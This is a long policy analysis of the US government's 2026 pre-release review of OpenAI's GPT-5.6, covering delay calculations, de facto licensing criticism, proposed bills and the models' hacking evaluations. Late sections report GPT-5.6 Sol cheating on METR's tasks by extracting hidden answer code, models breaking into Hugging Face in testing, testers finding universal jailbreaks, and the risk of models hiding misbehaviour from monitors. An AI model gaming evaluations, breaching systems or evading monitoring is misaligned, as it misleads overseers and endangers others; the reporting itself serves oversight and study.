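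Anthropic's customers, by comparison, lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July. OpenAI's delay was six days shorter and less disruptive. Around 20 partners had GPT-5.6 from the first day, and everyone else could keep using GPT-5.5. Anthropic had to switch off two models that people already relied on, and no outside customer could use either of them for the first two weeks.

These dates show that the preview was quicker than an export control, but calling it "the strongest path" implies that it was also better than the other alternatives. One of those was to decline and launch on 26 June. The June order gave officials no power to stop that, though they could have responded with an export control, as they had with Anthropic, or done nothing.

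As a rough calculation, suppose that refusing would have led to an export control with probability *p*, that the control would have lasted 19 days like Anthropic's, and that there would otherwise have been no delay. The expected delay from refusing is then 19 × *p* days, which is longer than the preview's thirteen days only if *p* is greater than 13/19, or about 68%. On these assumptions, the preview was the faster choice only if OpenAI could be fairly sure that the government would otherwise retaliate.

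But Altman did not know on 24 June that Anthropic's ban would last 19 days. If he thought a ban on GPT-5.6 might last 60 days, the preview had the shorter expected delay if the probability of a ban was above 22%. A ban would also have harmed OpenAI's relationship with officials it would have to work with on every later model. And if OpenAI did need two more weeks of testing, the preview delayed general release by less than thirteen days, which lowers the threshold further.

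The preview was therefore a reasonable choice given what OpenAI knew, and probably the quickest route to general release. But it was the quickest only because refusing carried a serious risk of something worse. That is awkward for the administration, because if the request had been as voluntary as the White House maintains, with no consequences for declining, OpenAI could have released the models to everyone sooner.

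According to Axios' source, OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the ban on Anthropic's models, and the White House had been able to preview what GPT-5.6 could do. This is a point in the administration's favour, because it means OpenAI was already cooperating when it had less to fear. But showing officials a model is a much smaller concession than letting them clear the model's first customers, and OpenAI made the larger concession only after the ban.

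### What a full review under the June order would add

GPT-5.6 arrived before the framework that the June order called for was in place. The order's full 30-day window, followed by a partner-only period as long as OpenAI's 13 days, would take 43 days. That is two-thirds of the 64 days between GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 preview, so OpenAI could fairly say that it would seriously slow its releases.

Forty-three days is close to a worst case for a partner period of that length, since it applies only if the finished model sits idle while officials test it. In practice, a company spends weeks on its own safety tests before a release, and the government can test at the same time. If the company's tests would have taken *T* days anyway, a 30-day government window adds 30 − *T* days, or nothing once *T* reaches 30. The partner-only period adds its full length to the delay, unless the company would have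 run one anyway.

| Overlap with the company's own testing | Days added | Share of 64 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 67% |
| 14 days of the government's window | 29 | 45% |
| The whole window | 13 | 20% |
| The whole window and the partner period | 0 | 0% |

Good evidence suggests that the two can overlap. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5, published on release day in April, lists tests of the model's hacking ability by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. That model was released without any request for a restricted start. OpenAI also spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6's safeguards before the preview began. If officials had been testing throughout those weeks, at least part of the order's window would have passed by 26 June.

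Full overlap is harder to achieve than it looks in the table. Officials want to see models close to their final form, which shortens the period in which both sides can usefully work on the same version. Under the August framework, companies are also supposed to limit their employees' access to a model during the review, which could slow the internal tests meant to run in parallel. If officials find a problem near the end, fixing it and testing again takes extra time, even with good planning.

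The partner-only period is more uncertain than the government's window, which companies can plan around because it lasts at most 30 days. The order sets no limit on the partner-only period, so officials could ask for two months, and a company's only formal protection is its right to refuse. OpenAI's wish for a "repeatable process" makes most sense as a request for such a limit.

### Astra and the releases after it

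Once the framework existed, OpenAI's next big model, Astra, spent longer on hold than GPT-5.6 had, and this time OpenAI imposed the hold itself.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the top level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines this level as the ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attacks on such targets given only a general goal. GPT-5.6 had been one level lower, at High. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

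On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes delays to "parts of Astra's development and release" over several weeks while engineers strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The hold lasted 27 days from the announcement on 7 August, about twice as long as the GPT-5.6 preview.

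The 27 days don't measure exactly how late Astra was, because OpenAI never published its target date. They also don't include an earlier interruption to Astra's training. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test (MacRumors, 2026). Astra was not involved, but OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra until 28 August.

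The government reviewed Astra before its release. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted it under the voluntary framework. Neither OpenAI nor the government has said how long the review took. On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it was still planning to arrange government testing, so most of that testing probably took place during the 27 days when the company was working on safeguards anyway. If so, the review added little or nothing to the delay, as in the last two rows of the table.

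Astra also began with selected customers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in the Daybreak programme got it first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI told Forlini that the slow start would also give it time to add computing capacity for a very large model. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a smaller group of testers. Deutscher's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the company offered Daybreak participants $1 billion in credits to help government agencies, utilities and other essential services improve their security.

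This looks a lot like the arrangement OpenAI criticised in June. The important differences are that OpenAI gave its own reasons for the restricted start and expected it to last days. Officials may also have helped choose the first Astra customers, since the June order lets the government and a developer choose trusted partners together, but OpenAI did not describe the release that way. Its June objection makes more sense as an objection to the government controlling the list than to having a list.

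Neither the review nor the hold had a clear lasting effect on the pace of OpenAI's releases. Astra came out 56 days after the general release of GPT-5.6, compared with 77 days between the general releases of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The 56-day figure slightly understates the wait, because most customers got Astra a few days later, and the comparison is also imperfect because companies develop several models at once. The June preview had a clearer effect on GPT-5.6 itself, which was OpenAI's best model for 69 days but was unavailable to most customers for the first 13.

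When GPT-5.6 came out in July, Altman said that government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and that he expected the next model to go more smoothly. The process does seem to have been quick for Astra, but it is less clear that it was understandable. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that Astra had gone through the company's "standard testing process" with the government, and he praised the partnership. Asked what the process was, he declined to explain, saying he didn't want to "misstate anything". Outsiders also can't judge whether the process is fair, because the framework is unpublished.

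OpenAI pulled the launch of its next model, GPT-6.1, on 29 September over security worries, according to *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026). GPT-6.2 followed in the autumn in two versions, Astra for the hardest work and Sol for everyday use, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog when they became available to developers. MacRumors reported that by 23 November OpenAI was bringing a version of GPT-6.2 Sol to ordinary conversations in ChatGPT, so the new generation was out no more than 81 days after GPT-6 Astra. It is less clear than with GPT-6 Astra whether officials tested GPT-6.2 first. The framework covers closed, state-of-the-art models that pose national security risks, so it probably covers the successor to a model that OpenAI had rated Critical.

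## The critics' case: licensing without a law

Congress normally creates a licensing system by passing a law that sets out who needs permission, what they have to show to get it and where they can appeal a refusal. Critics who call the GPT-5.6 review de facto licensing argue that the Trump administration acquired the power to withhold permission without any of this. They include libertarians, a former Trump adviser and a left-leaning think tank, and they agree on the problem much more than on the remedy.

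### Why critics call it a licence

Critics argue that even a polite request was hard for OpenAI to refuse on 24 June, because the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models twelve days earlier. Officials had published no criteria, so OpenAI could not look up what would satisfy them. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. OpenAI also had nowhere to appeal. A company can challenge an order in court, but a judge has very little to review if the company has agreed to a request.

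Dean Ball, the main drafter of Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, had predicted something like this when Trump signed the June order. On 26 June, the day the preview began, he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order was really creating an involuntary licensing regime, although it described the testing as voluntary. A major problem, he wrote, was that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". He added that administration officials themselves did not seem to know which safety measures would make them comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

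By then Ball had an interest in the matter, because he had announced that he was joining OpenAI to build a policy team (Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*). But he had made the same complaint on behalf of OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic. After an earlier White House request to the company, he called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

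He also argued, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that developers earn back much of the cost of training a model in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay uses up part of that period. The preview took up almost a fifth of GPT-5.6's time as OpenAI's best model. The share of revenue lost was probably smaller, because customers could keep paying for GPT-5.5 and many will have kept using GPT-5.6 after its successor came out.

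In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner, the center's head of technology policy, accepts that no single step created a licence. He bases his case on the sequence of events. The export control came first, then OpenAI's limited preview, which Altman announced on X as "bad news", and then press reports of a green light for the public launch. Conner argues that the president can now in effect set the standards for a new model, choose who gets it early and decide when the public can have it. In his view, officials don't need to threaten anyone again, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

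By October, Conner (2026) was still asking basic questions about the unpublished framework in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. One is whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 before its release. If the framework rules out such tests, the public loses a check on new models that is independent of the US government.

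The libertarian version of this case predates the GPT-5.6 request. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, told Politico on 15 June that the government's vetting was "not voluntary at all". In the same interview, which the institute republished as *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he said the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". He worried that "politically unfavored" companies would have to pull models on a Friday afternoon to satisfy a few officials.

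The request to OpenAI nine days later partly undercuts Thierer's explanation, because OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House and officials still asked it to hold back a model. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, wrote that people had wondered since 12 June whether the government was singling out Anthropic or had a new policy for the whole industry, and that the GPT-5.6 news answered the question. Unlike a grudge against Anthropic, a general practice of clearing powerful models can explain both cases. The OpenAI case therefore strengthens Thierer's claim about licensing but weakens his claim about the motive.

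### The risk of favouritism

Conner's most serious warning is that an administration could abuse a secret process. It could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. The president could block one company's model and allow the release of one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Officials could also demand changes to a model's answers about politics as a condition of release. Conner does not claim that any of this has happened.

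Free-market groups have similar worries. The James Madison Institute argues that if government approval is all that stands between a lab and its revenue, officials can extract concessions unrelated to safety. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute praised the June order for rejecting formal licensing but was uneasy about the government's role in choosing partners.

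J. Benton Heath sees a different kind of favouritism, one that benefits the largest companies. In Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), he points out that the order never defines "trusted partner", and that the government and a developer could agree never to release a model to anyone else. Leading companies may like such a system because it gives them official approval and keeps smaller competitors out. Heath notes that the law firm A&O Shearman was already advising clients to approach agencies early and position themselves to become trusted partners.

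There is no documented case of favouritism in the GPT-5.6 review. The government treated OpenAI and Anthropic differently, and there are two plausible explanations. Officials say that Anthropic was reckless and that they found OpenAI cooperative. A critic could answer that the Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and officials who acted fairly can't prove it. The same is true of how the roughly 20 organisations in the preview were chosen. Their names are secret, and companies that wanted to join had no way to apply, as the law firm Steptoe noted in *The Weekly Inference*.

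### What critics can document and what they infer

Most of the critics' factual claims are well supported. OpenAI confirmed that the government made the request, the dates are on record, and the White House still refuses to publish the framework.

The claim that OpenAI complied out of fear is an inference, and no OpenAI executive is on record as saying so. Conner writes that it is "certain" the company took note of what had happened to Anthropic. It surely did, but it also had other reasons to agree. It had been working with officials before the export control, and it still had safety tests to finish. Heath's account adds that a leading developer may want to help design the system it will be subject to. He cites an OpenAI executive who told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems. That is compatible with OpenAI's opposition to mandatory approval,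 since a government can require a test without having the power to block a release.

Fear was probably one of several reasons Altman agreed to the government's request. But the critics' case depends on what officials would have done if he had refused, not on what he felt. Nobody outside the government knows what they would have done, because no company is known to have turned down such a request since the export control.

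Defenders of the administration point first to the order's disclaimer. Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, welcomed the order because it "properly rejects" mandatory licensing. But Heath argues in his legal analysis that the president could not have created a mandatory system without some basis in statute, and that the courts would have stopped him if he had tried. If he is right, the disclaimer gave up a power Trump never had and left his existing powers intact, including the export controls that officials used ten days later.

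A second reply to the critics is that OpenAI agreed to the limited release and gave its own reasons. Its consent is weak evidence that it chose freely, because a company facing a possible ban would also prefer a short preview to a ban.

A better reply is that the restriction was short. It lasted thirteen days, whereas Heath had feared it would be indefinite, and GPT-6 Astra reached paying customers within days of its first release. So far, officials have used whatever power they have over OpenAI's releases lightly. Shorter delays are easier on customers, but requiring officials' approval is still licensing, even if they grant it quickly.

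The term "de facto licensing" fits the preview better than the general release. Officials had to clear the preview's customer list, but OpenAI may have picked the general release date itself.

### Do holds help China?

Another common objection is that every hold on an American model helps Chinese companies. According to RANE, a risk-analysis firm, the restrictions threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals win in both developing AI models and selling them abroad. Trump had already withdrawn the May draft of the order over fears that it would slow American companies in the race with China, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026).

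Critics offer little evidence for this. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry as You Know It Died Today* warned that "China is rushing ahead" but presented the claim as opinion. Critics also disagree about which country is stricter. Daniel Eth, an AI safety researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, says the United States now restricts its most advanced AI more than China does, but the James Madison Institute says the Chinese government has a veto over which AI products its citizens can use.

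Ball at least explains how the harm would occur. The companies building $100 billion data centres assume they can sell to the whole world, and nobody would build them to serve a hundred customers picked by the government. He also said on the podcast that foreign partners had told him they feared Americans would switch off the models when they got angry. The export control on Anthropic seemed to confirm that fear. A foreign bank that saw this happen has good reason to keep a Chinese model as a backup.

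This argument is more convincing about sales than about technology. A company can keep training its next model during a hold on release, and Conner, a critic of the policy, still describes the leading American labs as clearly ahead. Thirteen days is very unlikely to change that. Losing foreign customers is a more realistic danger, especially if holds become frequent, but none of these critics names a customer who switched or a contract that an American company lost. The export control is also a better example of this danger than GPT-5.6, because it specifically excluded foreigners, whereas almost all Americans had to wait for GPT-5.6 too.

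### Less control or more

Free-market critics such as Crews object to officials having any say in releases, and think mandatory review would make this worse. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, who works at New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues by contrast in a Just Security article that the June order's main flaw is that review is voluntary. A voluntary system covers companies that cooperate, but can do nothing about a reckless developer or one that cooperates today and changes its mind next year.

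Opponents of mandatory review often say that nobody can measure the dangers of AI well enough to write them into law. Rosenblat agrees about many harms but not about hacking, because a model either can exploit a real flaw in a piece of software or it can't. The order already directs the NSA to build a test on this basis, so she thinks the remaining obstacle to a mandatory system is political.

She is right that hacking is easier to test for than, say, help with biological weapons, but setting the threshold is harder than she suggests. Someone has to decide how many flaws a model must be able to exploit, how difficult they must be and whether to test it with its safeguards on. Officials and Anthropic looked at the same jailbreak in June and disagreed about how dangerous it was. The test is also classified, so making it mandatory without publishing the standard would not address Ball's main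 complaint.

Ball is between the two groups. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that laws should cover large AI developers as companies, instead of particular models or uses. A regulator could then review a company's risk management throughout the year without having to decide on every release. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the restriction.

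### What a law would have to settle

A law on pre-release review would have to answer at least four questions that the GPT-5.6 episode left open: which models it covers, what time limit applies, what must be disclosed, and how courts can review decisions. A threshold based on computing power is easy to check but is a poor measure of what a model can do, while one based on ability needs a test that developers can understand. A time limit would matter most for the period when only trusted partners have a model. The law could require the criteria to be published while keeping the test questions secret, as schools do with exams. Decisions would need written reasons so that a judge has something to assess.

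Two bills introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July take up these questions. Both deal with emergencies, and neither would require the government to review models before release.

| | Review of GPT-5.6 | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | No published threshold | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already happened, such as loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
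| Time limit | None set (it lasted 13 days) | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | None |
| Disclosure | No public criteria or customer list | Public final orders, with redactions; all orders go to Congress within 3 days | Report to Congress |
| Appeal | None | Hearing at the Commerce Department, then federal court | Petition to Homeland Security, then federal appeals court |

#### The FRONTIER Act

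The bill would require any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks by the time of its release. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside organisations to assess their safety work. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier and broader draft, the Great American AI Act, included a voluntary federal testing programme. The sponsors left that programme out of the new bill.

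Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals most directly with the critics' complaint. It lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Each order must describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the restriction. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) interprets the section as Congress's attempt to take back control from the executive, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on these grounds.

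It would have given OpenAI and Anthropic less protection in June than this suggests. The Secretary can begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The department doesn't have to publish it, and until a final order follows, courts can hear only constitutional challenges. Anthropic's 18-day export control and OpenAI's 13-day preview would both have fitted within those 45 days. A developer's quickest remedy would be to ask the Secretary to lift the order, and he would have to respond within 14 days. The main benefit would be a written explanation, which Anthropic complained it never properly received.

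The rule that Section 8 is the only route also has a gap. It applies only to actions that officials take because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who cited a lesser security concern could argue that the rule didn't apply and use export controls as before. Informal requests are even harder for the bill to prevent. It would make unauthorised restrictions unenforceable and let developers sue over them, but a request isn't enforceable anyway, and a company anxious to stay on good terms with the White House is unlikely to sue.

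#### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require major developers to be able to slow down or shut off their models. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic and presents the bill as a response.

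But the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would not have authorised that action. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after an incident outside testing, such as a model causing large unintended damage or resisting an instruction to shut down. Amazon's researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which the bill does not list as an incident, and GPT-5.6 had not been released when officials asked OpenAI to restrict it. The bill also leaves export controls in place, so a future administration could do what this one did.

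### Prospects in the next Congress

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. Lieu said in August that his bill needed to pass "this year". In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as in House committees, where it had been since its introduction.

The FRONTIER Act has the better chance of being revived. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), and Democrats won both houses in the November elections. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Democratic sponsors, called the bill imperfect but said Congress needed one that could become law. Conner had already urged the next Congress to make the licensing system its top priority if the current Congress would not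 hold hearings.

Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets of a clause in the bill that would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. All three states lean Democratic, so some members of the new majority will probably want to narrow the clause. The Canary Institute also found that the bill gives the new Commerce official who would run the system no funding and no power to demand documents from companies.

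The president is a bigger obstacle. Trump would have to sign a law that limits his own power over AI models, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto. He might accept Section 8 in exchange for a single national standard, which the industry wants. A version without the exclusivity rule would be easier for him to sign, but it would leave officials free to make another request like the one OpenAI received in June.

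## Whether the tests justified holding GPT-5.6 back

The published tests support a short hold on Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models. They give little support for holding back Terra and almost none for Luna. Sol was much better than GPT-5.5 at turning known software flaws into attacks, and British government testers repeatedly got past its safeguards. But Sol did not complete an attack on either browser OpenAI tested it against, and OpenAI gave it the same hacking rating as GPT-5.5, which had been on sale since April.

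### Why all three models rated High

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates each model separately on hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and the ability to improve AI itself. For hacking, a model is rated High if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. Critical, the level OpenAI later gave to Astra, is for models that can attack well-protected systems without human help.

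OpenAI rated Sol, Terra and Luna High for hacking and biology, and below High for self-improvement. Under the company's rules, a High model can go on general release once its safeguards reduce the risk enough. GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were also rated High for hacking, and the White House had not asked OpenAI to hold back any of them. A model can improve a great deal and still be rated High, so the case for a hold depends on how much better GPT-5.6 was than GPT-5.5 and how well its safeguards worked.

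The biology rating complicates the government's position. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Sol scored higher than any model the group had tested before on three of its four knowledge tests. But the classified test in the June order covers only hacking, and the order sets no threshold for biology. If officials wanted to hold back models that could help people cause mass harm, biology was an equally good reason to do so.

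### What Sol could do with a known flaw

OpenAI ran several hacking tests on all three models. The simplest is a set of 63 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must break into a program or computer to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI chose puzzles that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved. Sol solved 96.7%, so the set is now too easy to measure further progress.

ExploitBench is a harder test that uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to build an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to make software do something it shouldn't. It doesn't have to find the flaw, because it gets the faulty source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. The graders check for 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any command the attacker chooses, and the score is the average share of the 16 that the model demonstrates.

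SEC-Bench Pro tests an earlier stage of the work. The model gets an old version of a browser's JavaScript engine and a broad hint about the type of flaw, and has to find the flaw and trigger it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the company's launch announcement, gives these scores:

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | 96.7% | 91.8% | 85.2% | 88.1% |
| ExploitBench | 73.5% | 52.9% | 33.2% | 47.9% |
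| SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2% | 57.7% | 48.9% | 45.8% |

Luna did worse than GPT-5.5 on two of the three tests and only slightly better on the third. Anyone who wanted to attack software in June could already pay for a more capable model, so keeping Luna from the public protected almost nobody. Terra did somewhat better than GPT-5.5 on all three tests, but its lead was much smaller than Sol's.

Sol's ExploitBench score is close to the 74.2% of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to a few organisations in April. OpenAI reported that Sol needed only about a third as many output tokens as Mythos, which lowers the bill for an attacker who wants to try thousands of targets. An official who thought Anthropic had been right to restrict Mythos had good reason to want the same for Sol.

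The 73.5% score includes credit for partial progress, so a model that demonstrated 12 of the 16 abilities on every flaw would score 75% without once taking full control of the program. ExploitGym gives no such credit, which makes it a better guide to how often attacks succeed. It has 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the core of the Linux operating system. The model gets an input that already triggers the flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. Sol succeeded on 24.9% within two hours, against 15.1% for GPT-5.5, and on 33.7% within six hours. OpenAI describes the two-hour result as almost double GPT-5.5's, but it is about 65% higher. In its results table, OpenAI compares Sol's six-hour score with GPT-5.5's 15.1%, which probably makes the gap look larger than it is.

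### What Sol could not do in the browser tests

OpenAI ruled out Critical mainly with a test called VulnLMP, in which a model has to find and exploit new flaws in widely used, well-defended software. The targets included Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, and Firefox. Sol worked for days at a time with a lot of computing power. It found flaws, reproduced the resulting crashes and explained what caused them. In its best runs, it also built parts of an exploit that gave it some control over the program. Sol got further with one flaw than GPT-5.5, which had only managed to crash the software.

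Sol never built a full chain, the series of exploits an attacker needs to get from a web page to control of the computer. According to OpenAI, it searched widely enough but was poor at judging which leads to pursue further. The company also applied the result to Terra and Luna, since both are weaker.

This is good evidence against a Critical rating, but it has limitations. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and a model that fails under one set of conditions may succeed with more computing power or better tools. The test also measures what Sol can do alone, but a skilled attacker could complete Sol's partial exploits by hand. That danger is more realistic than a model working unaided, and neither the rating nor the test captures it well.

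### Why outside testers disagree about the size of the improvement

Irregular, a security company that tested Sol for OpenAI, found it only as strong as GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. Irregular's hardest test asks models to find and exploit unknown flaws in products on sale. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205. Sol found some serious flaws, including one in a widely used database, but GPT-5.5 had also found the worst of them.

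The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a bigger difference. Sol completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally capable, a gap at least this wide would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. The institute judged that Sol could attack small company networks with weak security once it had a way in. GPT-5.5 already had some of this ability. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes it as the second model to complete one of the institute's full attack simulations.

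Epoch AI, a research group, combined test results into an index of how well models develop exploits. It found that Mythos and Sol both scored far above the earlier trend.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the tests measured different abilities. Sol improved most at exploiting known flaws, which ExploitBench, ExploitGym and Epoch's index measure, and least at finding new ones in finished products, which Irregular measured. The administration's argument for giving defenders a head start is based on the exploitation of known flaws, so the results support its reason for worrying about Sol. But they don't show that thirteen days was the right length for a hold, since a small hospital can take months to install a patch.

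OpenAI ran its hacking tests with reduced safeguards, so the tested model refused less than the one the public got. Ordinary customers could use only as much of the model's hacking ability as the public version's safeguards allowed.

### How well the safeguards held up

OpenAI uses several safeguards to keep attackers from misusing GPT-5.6. It trained the models to refuse harmful requests. While Sol or Terra writes an answer, small classifiers monitor the activity inside the model and can pause the answer, and a second AI model then checks whether it is dangerous. Automated systems also scan for suspicious patterns across a customer's conversations, and staff can suspend the account. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive abilities for customers it has vetted.

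OpenAI was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests without a redesign. An attack on a real system takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so a trick that works only once is of little use. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to 80 years on one Nvidia A100 chip. The best one it found initially let the model solve 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards, but this fell to 0% after OpenAI made changes.

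That 0% applies to a single jailbreak. UK AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. OpenAI worked to block each one they reported, but the institute expects further testing to turn up similar ones. Its testers had advantages over a real attacker, including access to the exact wording of the policy and the reasoning of the AI model that checks answers. A criminal group would need longer but would also have more time after the release.

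The British results are the best argument for holding Sol back. They also make the government's decisions in June hard to reconcile. Officials forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over a jailbreak that the company considered narrow. Four weeks later, GPT-5.6 went on general release, although a government institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing and expected more. Officials may have been satisfied because OpenAI had dealt with the known jailbreaks before launch, as Anthropic had by the time Fable 5 returned.

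### METR's estimates, from 11 hours to over 270

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its evaluation of Sol on 26 June, the day the preview began. It tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, the time horizon is not how long the model can keep running.

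METR uses more than 100 software tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%.

This method did not work well for Sol, because the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts a cheating run as a failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If METR counts those runs as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours. If it leaves them out, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

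The estimates are so far apart because the longest tasks largely determine where the curve reaches 50%, and Sol cheated on several of them. If METR counts those runs as failures, the curve falls to 50% at shorter tasks. If it counts them as successes, the curve stays above 50% past the longest task in the set, so METR has to guess where it would fall. If it leaves them out, it loses most of the information about long tasks.

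METR considers none of the three estimates reliable. The lowest may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. The highest gives Sol credit for a different skill from the one METR wanted to measure, although breaking into a test environment is itself a kind of hacking.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research, and could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on test results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's text and could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

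None of the three estimates measures hacking directly, so they are little help in deciding whether a hold was justified. The cheating was a more useful warning. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. But METR also wrote that models might learn to hide misbehaviour from OpenAI's monitoring, and that tests before release cannot rule this out. Checking for it would take deep access to a developer's internal systems.

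### What changed between 26 June and 9 July

OpenAI published two versions of its safety report, one on the first day of the preview and one on the day of the general release. Both give the same ratings and include the same main results from OpenAI's hacking tests. They differ mostly in what they say about outside testing and safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards as sufficient "for the preview period". In the July version, the company found them sufficient for general availability. The earlier wording could mean that OpenAI was not yet satisfied in June that the models were ready for everyone, or that it assessed only the release it was about to make, since the government had already asked for a preview.

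The July version adds UK AISI's hacking tests and jailbreaks, which the June version lacked. The newsletter article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* noted that readers had few independent results during the preview. OpenAI also added its account of four private firms' attempts to break the safeguards, its decision to block more requests, and stricter rules for vetted security researchers, who must now turn on extra account protection. OpenAI said it was taking steps to limit access for high-risk organisations and in high-risk countries. It did not say whether officials had asked for any of these changes.

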